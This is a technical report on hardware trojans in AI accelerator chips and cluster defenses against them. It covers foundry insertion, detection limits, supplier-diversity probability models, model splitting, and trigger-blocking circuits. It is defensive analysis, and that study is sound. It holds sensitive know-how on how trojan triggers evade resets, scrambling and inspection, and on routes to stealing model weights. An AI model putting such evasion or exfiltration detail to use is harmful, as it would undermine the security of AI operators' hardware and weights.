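# Cluster defenses against kill-switch, exfiltration and result-corruption trojans in AI chips

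## Hardware trojans, their payloads and the parts of an AI cluster

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, made before the chip reaches its buyer. *Hardware Trojans* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2011), a literature review for Australia's defence research agency, reports that people had raised the possibility by the early 1990s. The subject became a research field once most chip companies stopped making their own chips. They now send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies.

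AI depends heavily on this arrangement because companies train and run large models on clusters, which are thousands of specialised chips (accelerators) wired together, and only a handful of foundries can make the most advanced chips. An attacker inside a foundry might want any of three things. A kill switch stops or destroys the chips. Exfiltration moves secrets out of the cluster, especially the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model). Result corruption makes a chip return wrong answers while it appears to work. A defense against one of these may do nothing against another. For example, encrypting every cable in the building will not stop a hidden timer from shutting down the chips.

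### From the design file to the rack

Designers turn a specification into logic, then turn the logic into a layout, a file that sets the shape and position of every transistor and wire. The design house sends this file to the foundry, which uses it to make masks (the stencils that carry the circuit's pattern onto silicon) and print wafers. After the wafers are tested, the foundry or a contractor cuts them into dies and seals the dies in packages, where an accelerator usually sits beside stacks of memory from another manufacturer. Board makers mount the packages on circuit boards, and server makers build the boards into servers, which are trucked to the data centre.

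An attacker at the design stage might be a dishonest engineer, or someone who has tampered with the design software or with a circuit block that the company bought. Such an attacker can reach every copy of the chip, but the design house can still simulate and review the files that contain the change. A foundry-level attacker can also alter every copy, but does so during manufacture, after those checks are finished. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues point out in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* that simulating the design cannot cover a trojan that does not exist yet. The foundry also controls properties that no layout records, such as doping, the trace impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) write in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a fully malicious foundry has almost arbitrary control over the silicon,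 and that no practical defense is feasible against an attacker with no restrictions.

A courier, meaning anyone who handles the finished hardware on its way to the rack, can also do damage. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls the server and has installed an interposer, a device that sits between memory and processor, can replay stale encrypted data and defeat the memory protection of Intel and AMD server chips. But the courier needs an interposer for each server, and a technician who opens the case can find it, whereas a foundry-level change adds no parts to the board.

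Someone could insert a trojan at the foundry without its owners' knowledge. Dorschel and colleagues model the attacker as a single employee with access to the files, or an outsider who intercepts them during the hand-off. A group at Tallinn University of Technology also assumed one rogue engineer, and needed a little over 60 minutes to insert its trojans under laboratory conditions. A real attack would probably take at least that long. Knechtel and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove a rogue engineer could get such a change through a tightly scheduled and closely checked production line.

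Their own evidence comes from a contest on layouts for a 7-nanometre process. Four teams with a total of 23 designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours hardening the layouts, and three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to add trojans. Even the best-defended layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. The contest shows that a modern layout can still have room for a trojan, but nobody manufactured the chips, so it doesn't show whether a trojan would get through a real foundry.

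### Triggers and payloads

Most trojans have a trigger, which is the condition that activates them, and a payload, which is what they do once active. A trigger can be internal, such as a counter running out or the chip's temperature passing a threshold, or external, such as a pattern in the incoming data or a signal from another component. A few trojans have no trigger and are always on. Rare triggers make trojans hard to find, because a chip that meets the condition once in several years will behave normally in factory tests.

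The taxonomy that most later work builds on dates from 2010. It sorts trojans by the stage of insertion, the level of the design that the attacker alters, the activation mechanism, the location and the effect. It has four classes of effect, and Beaumont and colleagues list nearly the same four. They match the three payloads like this:

- **Change of functionality**, where the chip computes something other than what its designers intended, is result corruption if the chip goes on looking healthy.
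- **Leaking information** is the first half of exfiltration. The second half is getting the information out of the building; a chip that passes weights to its neighbour has not yet stolen anything.
- **Denial of service** is the kill switch, in temporary or permanent form.
- **Degraded performance** has no payload of its own here. It counts as a kill switch when the slowdown or the extra wear goes far enough to take the chip out of use.

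Security engineers use the same three categories under other names. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI accelerators, finds that trojans can undermine all three classic security properties: integrity (result corruption), confidentiality (exfiltration) and availability (the kill switch).

### The parts of a cluster

The accelerator does the arithmetic. Its memory, usually in the same package, holds the weights while the model runs. A large model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so fast links and switches connect many accelerators, which pass weights and intermediate results to one another. Network cards connect each server to the rest of the cluster over longer distances. Each server also has a host processor, an ordinary CPU that runs the operating system and hands work to the accelerators. A management controller, which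 is a separate computer in the server, lets operators switch the server on and off, monitor its temperature and update its firmware. The outer boundary is the equipment through which anything enters or leaves the cluster.

Where encryption starts and stops mostly determines which of these parts handle readable weights. The most detailed public proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft meant to protect AI models from the best-resourced state operations. Under the draft, data would enter the accelerator encrypted, be readable only inside it, and leave encrypted.

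| Part | No encryption inside the cluster | Encryption that starts and ends in the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Readable weights | Readable weights |
| Accelerator memory | Readable weights | Readable weights |
| Links and switches between accelerators | Readable weights | Encrypted data |
| Network cards | Readable weights | Encrypted data |
| Host processor | Readable weights | Encrypted data |
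| Management controller | Normally none | Normally none |
| Outer boundary | Whatever leaves the cluster | Whatever leaves the cluster |

The first two rows stay the same because sensitive data must exist unencrypted during computation, as Thiergart and colleagues point out. Lee and colleagues note that some security models for graphics chips trust memory inside the package, since nobody can tap a connection that never leaves it. This is a fair argument about eavesdroppers, but it does not apply to a trojan in the memory chip itself.

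The right-hand column is also partly aspirational. Thiergart and colleagues report that on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification still depend on a protected area of the host CPU. A builder who buys such hardware should therefore count the host among the parts that can expose weights. The management controller has no need to handle weights, but it can cut a server's power, which makes it an obvious place for a kill switch.

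### Why detection before delivery cannot be assumed

One defense is to find the trojan before the chip goes into service. Research on this is divided by what the defender examines, which matters a lot for foundry attacks.

One line of work searches a chip's design for trojans. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) tested three machine-learning detectors that read a netlist, the list of a chip's gates and the connections between them. The team trained the detectors on a public collection of small circuits, then hid trojan-like structures, with harmless stand-ins for payloads, in seven larger designs of 30,000 to 1.78 million nodes. HW2VEC fell to chance level on the rarest triggers by the second design and could not process the four largest. Netwise lost sensitivity on those four. NetVGE did best, marking the affected regions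 with an overall accuracy of 49% to 70%, but none of the three pinpointed the trigger. Netwise and NetVGE came from the team's own research group, so the poor results can't be explained by a choice of weak rival detectors. The designs were also small by commercial standards, since production netlists have tens to hundreds of millions of cells by the paper's estimate.

This experiment shows that automated search struggles at scale even when the defender has the complete netlist, so design-stage trojans are hard to rule out this way. It shows nothing directly about trojans inserted at the foundry, which don't appear in any netlist, so even a perfect score would not have helped against them.

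To detect changes made by a foundry, the defender has to compare the suspect chip with a clean design file. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) did this for four chips made in processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. The researchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to match each standard cell (a small prefabricated block of logic) against the layout. One part of the team had introduced ten changes per chip without telling the other where they were. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three they missed were on the 28-nanometre chip. There were about 500 false alarms among 3.4 million cells.

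Of the two experiments, this one is more relevant to foundry insertion, although the team could not alter finished chips and altered the design files instead. This is a reasonable substitute because the method looks only for mismatches between the chip and its design files. However, the experiment tests added and replaced cells, not changes to doping.

The larger worry is the time needed to image a full-size chip. Imaging took 23 to 53 hours per chip, for areas of one or two square millimetres. The 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours for just under one square millimetre, and at that rate a single microscope would need more than three years to image an accelerator die of 800 square millimetres. This extrapolation is crude, because better microscopes working in parallel would shorten the job and the finer features of a current accelerator would lengthen it.

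Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with an improved matching method, which missed none of the planted changes at any of the four process sizes. But in every process they also found pairs of cells that perform different logic and look identical or nearly identical in the images, and the smallest process had the most pairs. To show that this mattered, they designed a version of a small open-source processor with a backdoor that this kind of inspection would miss. Designers can avoid the look-alike cells with little added area or lost speed if they know which cells these are before the chip goes to the foundry.

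Even a perfect inspection is also limited because it destroys the chip. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers on both studies, told the trade fair COMPAMED that the method can detect trojans but cannot supply chips guaranteed to be free of them, although checking a few random chips from a batch could rule trojans out with high probability. That holds if the foundry altered the whole batch, but *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) raises the case of a foundry that alters only some of the chips. If a fraction *f* of a large batch carries the trojan, the chance that *n* flawless inspections find at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Inspecting five chips gives a 41% chance if one chip in ten is altered and about a 5% chance if one in a hundred is. Sampling is therefore a decent check against attacks that need trojans in most of the fleet, but it is likely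 to miss those that need only a few altered chips.

Tests that leave the chip intact also have limits. Measurements of power draw or magnetic fields often need a trustworthy reference chip, which a buyer doesn't have if they distrust the only foundry that makes the chip. Functional tests detect a dormant trojan only if they happen to trigger it. *TroPUF* (2026) gives an example involving physical unclonable functions, circuits that give each chip a fingerprint from tiny manufacturing differences. Versions with a dormant trojan showed no meaningful difference in behavior from clean ones and met the usual quality criteria.

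### The public record

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a foundry-inserted trojan in an AI chip. Researchers have demonstrated trojans in AI accelerators, and a few groups have manufactured other kinds of chips with trojans to study them. Known cases in the field involve other threats, such as the counterfeit Cisco routers that the FBI traced to US defense, finance and university networks between 2004 and 2006. The sellers seem to have wanted only money. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) leads with GPU memory exploits, server firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips, none of which requires a compromised foundry.

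The absence of known cases is some evidence that hardware trojans are rare, since a foundry caught inserting one would lose its customers. But this evidence is weaker than it would be for software, where thousands of people analyze programs every day. Hardly anyone photographs an accelerator cell by cell, and a trojan gives no other sign until it is triggered.

### Containment

Detection means finding a trojan, and containment means limiting the harm from one that nobody has found. Beaumont and colleagues argued for containment as early as 2011. They reasoned that prevention and detection methods offered statistical assurance at best, so systems would have to operate securely with trojans present. They knew of no general way to do this.

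In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues rely on a physical cap on outgoing data to stop the theft of weights even when other measures fail. This seems at odds with their warning that an attacker who can modify a chip during design or manufacture can install "hardware backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms". They ask chip makers to guard against tampering throughout both stages, but a chip with a dormant trojan can still pass the draft's acceptance tests, which check on a sample of accelerators that the security features work as specified.

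The two positions are compatible if the warning applies to mechanisms inside the altered chip (its memory isolation, keys and proofs of identity). A data cap in separate equipment keeps working whatever the accelerator does, as long as the attacker has not also tampered with that equipment. Beaumont and colleagues concluded that any system that resists trojans will probably always need some small set of hardware that its builder has to trust.

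## How many chips each payload needs

Since nobody can rule out trojans before delivery, one precaution is supplier mixing, which means using chips from several vendors or foundries for the same function. The US standards agency NIST has two security controls of this kind, and Thiergart and colleagues include both in their draft.

Under SR-3(1), an organisation buys chosen components from a diverse set of sources. NIST argues that this can make a successful supply chain attack less likely and reduce the damage if one happens. Under SC-29, the organisation uses diverse technologies within the system. NIST expects this to protect against common-mode failures, in which many components fail for the same reason, including failures caused by supply chain attacks. It also warns that the added complexity could lead to mistakes. CSF Tools' *SC-29* shows the control in none of NIST's baselines (the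 standard packages of controls), so it is optional even for high-impact systems.

Whether diversity helps depends on what the attacker wants. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies ideas from reliability engineering to deliberate attacks. It distinguishes a 1-out-of-N system, which keeps working if any one of its N parts survives, from a series system, which fails if any one part fails. Its example is the internet's 13 root name servers. Fires and floods at separate sites are close to independent, so 13 servers are far safer than one. But if an attacker can subvert the whole set by breaking into a single server, the 13 servers are a series system.

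Securosis' *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* makes a similar point about software. If an office runs several desktop operating systems, a hole in one will not take down all the machines. But when a web application combines several frameworks, a hole in any of them can generally expose the whole application, so each framework just adds places to attack.

### The threshold argument

A cluster can be a 1-out-of-N system against one payload and a series system against another. The argument has five premises:

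1. A foundry-level attacker can alter every copy of a chip, so the compromised share of a fleet tends to grow in steps the size of one supplier's share.
2. A kill switch must reach enough chips to matter.
3. Exfiltration needs only chips that together see the whole secret, plus one way out of the cluster.
4. Result corruption must survive whatever comparison the builder makes with honest chips.
5. Adding a supplier makes it less likely that all the chips are compromised, but more likely that some are.

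If these hold, mixing suppliers should help against kill switches but do little against exfiltration, or even make it more likely. It should help against result corruption only if the builder compares results across suppliers.

Premise 1 has exceptions, because a foundry could alter only part of a batch, but an attacker who wants to stop a whole fleet has little reason to do that. Premise 2 depends on where the chips sit as well as how many there are. If a builder buys accelerators from two vendors but all the network switches from one, a kill switch in the network switches would cut off both halves of the fleet, and having a second accelerator vendor would not help.

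The number of chips in premise 3 can be very small. A Rubin GPU, Nvidia's current top accelerator, has 288 GB of memory, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data*. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, so four of these GPUs could hold all of it, and a cluster might have tens of thousands. Sometimes one chip is enough, because in fully sharded data parallelism, a common training method, each accelerator stores a slice of the model but fetches each layer in full just before using it. A single accelerator can therefore read all the weights over one pass through the model.

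Stealing the weights also requires a way to send them out of the cluster, which is probably harder than reading them. Compromising one supplier may therefore let an attacker read the weights but not steal them.

Premise 4 depends on which chips' results the builder compares. Two accelerators with the same trojan can return the same wrong answer, in which case comparing them would not reveal the error. If the second accelerator comes from another supplier, the attacker needs both designs to make the same mistake on the same input, which is harder than getting a trojan into each. If the builder doesn't compare results at all, one trojaned chip can corrupt any work that passes through it.

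### The probability model

Premise 5 is easiest to check with numbers. Suppose an attacker compromises each supplier independently with probability *p*, and the foundry they share with probability *q*. Here *p* covers everything specific to one supplier, such as a dishonest designer, or a foundry employee who can reach only that customer's files. The other probability, *q*, covers an attacker who can alter the chips of every supplier that uses the foundry. If *n* suppliers each provide an equal share of the fleet, then:

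- the chance that all the chips are compromised is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ;
- the chance that at least one supplier's chips are compromised is 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ;
- the expected share of compromised chips is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*.

This example uses *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.03, which are illustrative values because nobody has the data to estimate them. With one supplier, the chance of compromise is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05, or 7.85%. With two, the chance that every chip is compromised falls to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0025, or about 3.2%, but the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 1 − 0.97 × 0.9025, or about 12.5%. The expected compromised share stays at 7.85% because its formula does not include *n*.

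| Arrangement | All chips compromised | At least some compromised | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, one foundry | 7.85% | 7.85% | 7.85% |
| Two suppliers, one foundry | 3.2% | 12.5% | 7.85% |
| Three suppliers, one foundry | 3.0% | 16.8% | 7.85% |
| Two suppliers, each with its own foundry | 0.6% | 15.1% | 7.85% |
| One supplier with two products, each from its own foundry | 5.1% | 10.6% | 7.85% |

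Adding a second supplier more than halves the chance that an attacker can stop the whole cluster, but it raises by more than half the chance that a hostile party has a trojan near the weights. Mixing suppliers doesn't reduce the average number of trojans. It replaces some of the risk of a total compromise with a larger risk of a partial one, which helps against a kill switch but makes exfiltration more likely.

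For result corruption, the relevant column depends on the builder's checks. If the builder compares every result across two suppliers, a wrong answer can pass only when both are compromised, so 3.2% is an upper limit. If it makes no comparison, 12.5% applies.

A third supplier hardly changes the chance of total compromise, because the 3% risk from the shared foundry remains however many brands the builder buys. Giving each supplier its own foundry cuts the chance of total compromise to 0.6%, but raises the chance of a partial compromise to 15.1%. For two suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised equals the sum of their individual chances minus the chance that both are. A measure that makes joint compromise rarer without making either supplier safer must therefore make partial compromise more likely.

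Littlewood and Strigini give a formula that separates out the effect of a common cause. They wrote it for two intrusion detectors, A and B, which might both miss the same attack:

P(A and B both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the average chances that each fails, and the covariance measures how much the two tend to fail under the same conditions. The formula also applies to two chip suppliers if "failing" means being compromised and the shared condition is the state of the foundry. Q_A × Q_B is then 0.0785 × 0.0785, or about 0.6%, and the shared foundry adds a covariance of about 2.6 percentage points, which is most of the 3.2% chance that both suppliers are compromised.

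The same thing has happened with software. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with real programs found strongly correlated failures, and that in some experiments the covariance was much larger than the product of the two failure probabilities. Pairs of different programs were still much more reliable on average than single programs.

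### How far to trust the numbers

Littlewood and Strigini defend models that use invented probabilities because they can be used to show that one design is better than another over a wide range of inputs, and because they let others see and question an expert's assumptions. They accept that statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments.

This model does fairly well by that standard. For any *p* and *q* between zero and one, adding a second equally trustworthy supplier lowers the chance of total compromise, raises the chance of partial compromise and does not change the expected share. The size of the benefit is much less certain. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.07, a single supplier carries about the same risk as before, 7.9%, but a second one lowers the chance of total compromise only to 7.0%. If most of the risk is in the foundry, buying another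 brand made at the same foundry is nearly useless against a kill switch.

The model also assumes that the second supplier is as trustworthy as the first. If its own chance of compromise is 10% instead of 5%, the expected share of compromised chips rises to 10.3% and the chance of partial compromise to 17.1%, but the chance of total compromise is still only 3.5%. Littlewood and Strigini describe this as a trade-off between how good the individual parts are and how different they are. A builder worried mainly about stolen weights should be reluctant to add a less trustworthy supplier for variety.

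The sizes of the shares matter too. If the builder could cope with losing a minority of the fleet but not most of it, an 80/20 split between two suppliers adds no protection, because compromising the larger one is enough and the chance of that is still 7.85%. If the threshold is half the fleet, three equal suppliers are better than the table suggests. An attacker would need to compromise at least two of them, so the chance of losing at least half the fleet is about 3.7%, compared with 12.5% with two equal suppliers. These figures don't cover whether the surviving chips could do useful work after a shutdown.

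### Which brands share a foundry

Nobody knows how *q* compares with *p* for real chips, but public documents show how often separate brands share a manufacturer. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names TSMC, the world's largest foundry, and Samsung as the foundries that make its wafers. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and packages chips with CoWoS, a process TSMC developed. The company writes that it has expanded its supplier relationships to build redundancy, and that its supply chain is still mainly concentrated in Asia.

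AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, also uses TSMC. Morgan (2026), in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, attributes much of the early demand for TSMC's 2-nanometre process to AMD's MI450 GPUs and Venice server processors. Nvidia drove early demand for the 4-nanometre process in the same way a few years earlier. A builder who splits an order between Nvidia and AMD GPUs therefore still relies mostly on one foundry.

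The switches do little to reduce dependence on the same foundries. Nvidia sells its own switches, and its report lists the same two foundries for its wafers in general. Broadcom, another large seller of switch chips, has long relied on TSMC for most of its wafers.

A shared foundry is not always a common cause, however. An engineer on the 2-nanometre line may have no access to chips made on an older process, so that kind of attack belongs in *p*. The foundry is a common cause when the attacker controls its management or its central handling of design files, or is a government that can put pressure on the company. Morgan reports that TSMC is adding four more factories in Arizona for processes of 2 nanometres and below, on top of a 3-nanometre plant that mirrors new ones in Taiwan and Japan. Buying from two sites could protect against a rogue employee at one of them, but not against someone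 who alters a design file that both sites use.

The best choice would be foundries that the same attacker is unlikely to reach. Littlewood and Strigini note that distance between servers can push successful attacks towards negative correlation, because an enemy with limited resources cannot attack every place at once. Using foundries under different governments might have the same effect. This would reduce the risk of one attacker compromising both but not remove it, since a state could still recruit people at each.

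Nvidia's newest inference product pairs Rubin GPUs with the Groq 3 LPU, a chip for running models quickly. The LPU is based on technology licensed from the start-up Groq, and Samsung manufactures it on a 4-nanometre process, according to 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026). If TSMC makes the GPUs, this is close to the last row of the table, where the foundries differ but the supplier is the same. With the illustrative inputs, both chips in that row are compromised 5.1% of the time, which is worse than with two suppliers sharing a foundry. That ranking depends on *p* being larger than *q*, and the LPU's design risk is probably partly separate from the GPUs' because the LPU originated at Groq.

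Memory also matters because it holds readable weights. Samsung makes the LPU and is one of Nvidia's three memory suppliers, so a compromise at Samsung could affect both sides of such a system even though different foundries made the processors. *AI: TSMC, the 'Fed of AI', Eyes Memory* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report by The Information that TSMC is considering making advanced memory at Nvidia's request. TSMC would then make both the processor and the memory beside it for some accelerators, and an attacker who now has to compromise two companies to reach both parts would need to compromise only one.

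Thiergart and colleagues ask for a diverse supply base "where feasible", and for compensating measures where the market offers too few suppliers. They apply SC-29 only to the two encryptors in series on each link between sites, where an eavesdropper would have to defeat both. They count the encryptors' suppliers as different if different companies produce the encryptors, so both encryptors could still contain chips from the same foundry.

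### Splitting a model between suppliers

Splitting a model between suppliers is a hard case for the claim that mixing does little against exfiltration. Suppose the builder puts half of the model's layers on one supplier's chips and half on another's, and never lets either supplier's chips hold the other half. Compromising one supplier would then expose only part of the weights, and an attacker would need both to get the whole model. The relevant chance in the example would therefore be 3.2% instead of 12.5%.

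Splitting a model's layers between suppliers resembles secret sharing, which Littlewood and Strigini cite as a way to limit what an attacker learns from breaking into some of a system's servers. In classic secret sharing, someone who holds too few shares learns nothing about the secret. Splitting by layers is weaker, because each supplier's chips hold their own layers in full. They also handle the data that passes to and from the other supplier's layers, which might help a thief train replacements for the missing part. Still, half a model is worth much less than a whole one, so the split would be a real gain if it could be maintained.

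Companies already run one model across different kinds of chips, for speed. Answering a request has two stages: prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, and decode, in which it produces the answer one token (a fragment of text) at a time. Nvidia lists three ways to divide the work between Rubin GPUs and racks of LPUs, and none of them keeps the whole model away from the GPUs:

- **Split by stage.** The GPUs do prefill and the LPUs do decode from weights in their own memory, as Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* describes. Both stages use every layer, so both kinds of chip need a full copy of the weights.
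- **Split within each layer.** During decode, the GPUs handle attention, which relates the tokens to one another, and the LPUs handle the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. The LPUs then need only the feed-forward weights, although these are most of the weights in a typical large model. But Nvidia also leaves prefill to the GPUs, which implies that they still hold everything.
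- **Drafting.** A smaller model proposes tokens and the main model checks them. If the LPUs run only the small model, they never hold the main model's weights, but the GPUs do.

The second and third arrangements could keep a compromised LPU from accessing the full model, but a compromised GPU can access all of it in every arrangement.

The LPUs' small memories would make stealing a model slower and more complicated, but the attacker wouldn't need to compromise a second supplier. Each LPU has only 500 MB, according to CRN, so the trillion-parameter model from earlier would need about 2,000 of them, or eight racks. An attacker would have to collect pieces of the model from all of these chips, but a trojan in the LPU's design would be in every one.

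A builder could design a stricter split than Nvidia's, but it would have to hold for every copy of the model for as long as the weights are worth stealing, and ordinary operations make that harder.

Full copies of the weights are the most direct problem. Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research (studying a model's internal workings) as activities that need direct access to the weights. They allow several enclaves, the isolated parts of the network where these activities take place, as long as each stays in a single building, so an organisation that runs the model at two sites needs at least two full copies. Each layer must run on the same supplier's chips in all of these activities. If one research team loads the whole model onto one supplier's accelerators, even briefly, the split no longer protects that version of the model.

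Rescheduled jobs can undo it more gradually. When a server fails or another job needs the space, the scheduler may restart a model on different chips. If it randomly assigns each layer to one of two suppliers' chips every time, then after *r* placements a given supplier's chips have held an average of 1 − (1/2)ʳ of the layers at least once. That average is 97% after five placements and 99.9% after ten. A trojan would need to save or send out the layers on its chips each time, and during training the layers copied earlier would be out of date. During inference the weights don't change, so layers copied at different times would still fit together. The builder can prevent this by permanently tying each layer to one supplier, but must then keep spare chips from both.

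Checkpoints are copies of the model that a cluster saves during training to recover from crashes. If one server assembles the checkpoint, every part of that server that handles unencrypted data can read the full model. If each accelerator saves its own layers, the storage system still receives all of them. Encrypting the layers on each supplier's chips under different keys before they leave the accelerator would prevent this exposure, as long as a restart never loads one supplier's keys onto the other's chips.

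So a strict split is possible in principle, and would be an exception to the claim that mixing does little against exfiltration. But when every request must pass through both suppliers' chips, disabling either supplier's chips stops the model. In the example, the chance that an attacker can steal the full weights falls to 3.2%, but the chance that an attacker can shut the model down rises to 12.5%, the reverse of what happens in an ordinary mixed fleet. The model may also depend on more than the two main chips. According to *Nvidia Inference* (2026), an engineer's blog post, one tray of 16 LPUs also contains two Altera programmable chips, an Intel processor and an Nvidia BlueField-4 module. If the tray needs all of these parts to work, a kill switch in any one of them can stop it.

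Nvidia's arrangement may be less fragile, because GPUs that hold the full model could in principle take over decode, though more slowly, if the LPUs failed. But this fallback requires the GPUs to hold all the weights, which a strict split is meant to prevent.

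## Keeping a trojan from receiving its trigger

Mixing suppliers helps against some payloads but weakens the defense against others. Blocking triggers could in principle stop kill-switch, exfiltration and result-corruption trojans alike, because a trojan does no harm while dormant.

How feasible it is to keep a trojan from receiving its trigger depends on the trigger. In *Bomberman*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues divide triggers for dormant trojans into two groups. A time-based trigger moves closer to firing the longer the chip runs. The simplest ones count clock cycles, and others count irregular events. In *FINN-Tro* (2026), for example, a trigger inside an inference accelerator counts completed inferences. A data-based trigger, or cheat code, responds to a particular value or sequence of values in the chip's input. A physical condition, such as a dip in the supply voltage, can also trigger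 a trojan.

### Three measures inside the chip

In 2011 Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University proposed one measure against timers and two against cheat codes. Waksman's doctoral thesis, *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (2014), explains all three in detail and reports their overhead.

Regular power resets keep a timer from triggering a trojan. Before manufacture, engineers simulate a design for perhaps 10 million clock cycles per test. If nothing goes wrong in that time, any timer in the design must be set for longer. Cutting the power before 10 million cycles have passed restarts the timer, so it never fires. Waksman's example is a timer that fires after 2⁴⁰ cycles, or about 18 minutes at one billion cycles per second. At that speed, 10 million cycles take a hundredth of a second, so the power must be reset more than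 100 times a second. This is practical for a block of circuitry that finishes each task quickly and can store elsewhere whatever data it needs to keep. A patent on the three measures, *System and methods for silencing hardware backdoors*, also requires that the interval between resets not exceed the validation period, and that the power stay off for at least one clock cycle.

Scrambling protects against trigger codes that arrive as a single value. If a block only moves or stores data, a small trusted circuit can combine each value with a random number on the way in and reverse this on the way out. If the block calculates, the circuit needs a mask it can still remove after the calculation. To square *x*, for instance, the trusted circuit picks a random *y*, sends *xy* to the block and divides the answer by *y*², since (*xy*)² = *x*²*y*². The block never receives *x*, so an *n*-bit code could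 get through only by coincidence, with a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ.

Randomly reordering operations protects against trigger codes spread over several inputs. Fifty memory operations can arrive in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ different orders, so a random shuffle is very unlikely to produce the order that activates a trojan. Where operations must stay in order, the circuit adds dummy operations instead. These must look like real operations, or an attacker could design a trigger that ignores them.

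In a small microcontroller that Waksman designed as a test, protection added about 7% to area and power, and a version that would scale to wider data added another 8%. Clock speed changed by no more than 1%. Scrambling a multiplier took seven extra adders, which roughly doubled the hardware for an 8-bit multiplier but hardly mattered at 32 to 64 bits. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a chip compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, needed far too much area. A single logic gate took up to 3 square millimetres, so about a hundred would have filled a server chip.

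These results apply to digital backdoors inserted during design. Waksman explicitly assumes a trustworthy foundry. His method relies on security engineers adding the protective circuits after the designers have finished, so that a dishonest designer cannot tamper with them. But the foundry acts after both groups, and could leave the circuits out or connect a trojan behind them.

Waksman interwove the protective circuits with a beacon, a circuit that draws power in a recognisable pattern when a tester enters a secret key. A tester who sees the pattern can confirm that the protective circuits survived manufacture, but not that the foundry added nothing else.

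### Triggers that get past them

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated a trojan that an attacker at the foundry could add to a finished layout. The team manufactured a small open-source processor at 65 nanometres, in which the trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip. In all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, it gave an ordinary program the privileges of the operating system. Five benchmark programs did not trigger it. The team concluded that measurements of power, temperature and delay would miss the trojan, and called for trusted circuits that monitor the chip's behaviour while it runs.

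A2's trigger is an analog circuit that builds up charge while a rarely used wire switches rapidly and loses it within microseconds once the wire stops switching. Power resets don't stop it because the attacker can finish the whole sequence between two resets. Scrambling the data doesn't help if the wire carries a control signal, such as an error flag. Reordering fails because the activating program repeats the same few operations, and shuffling identical operations changes nothing. Dummy operations could slow the build-up, but one version of the trigger still fired when the wire switched at under 2% of the fastest rate tested. By that measure, the dummies would have to outnumber the real operations by about 60 to 1.

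A2's practical weakness is that someone must run a specially written program on the chip. Yang and colleagues assumed the attacker could do this. They expected less direct routes to work too but didn't test any. A cluster that runs only its owner's code would close the route they demonstrated.

Later work, including *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018), tried to detect A2 in operation. According to *TAAL* (2019), the group's approach uses on-chip monitors that count how often likely target wires switch and raise an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold. *T-TER* (2019) objects that nobody can tell whether the foundry disabled R2D2, another on-chip defense against A2, while inserting the trojan. T-TER instead routes the most sensitive wires so that tampering leaves evidence, which someone then has to look for in the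 finished chip.

Always-on trojans have no trigger to block. Trippel and colleagues call them trivial to detect in testing, which is fair if the trojan produces wrong answers, but Yang and colleagues describe two earlier designs that don't. One is a circuit of about 100 gates that leaks an encryption key through the chip's power consumption. The other is a change to the manufacturing process that makes transistors wear out early. It acts as a slow and imprecise kill switch, and power resets do not undo the wear. To find it, a defender would have to destroy many chips to measure them.

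A timer can also survive a reset if it stores its count in memory that keeps its contents without power. Waksman considered this impractical in most blocks, because such memory needs a different design process, which colleagues would notice. He made an exception for chips that already include it. Accelerator boards fall under this exception, since they store firmware and error records that survive a power cut. A trojan that could write to that storage could resume its count after each reset.

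Random timers are a subtler problem. Imeson, Nejati and colleagues (2016), in *Non-Deterministic Timers for Hardware Trojan Activation*, pointed out that earlier work had covered only timers that fire at a fixed time. Suppose each chip's trojan has a one-in-a-million chance of firing on any day. Testing 1,000 chips for a day would have only a 0.1% chance of triggering it, and resets would not help because the chance doesn't depend on how long a chip has been running. In a cluster of 50,000 chips, one would fire about every 20 days on average. That could be enough to corrupt some results, but it would not stop a whole fleet at once.

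### Scrambling with an untrusted manufacturer

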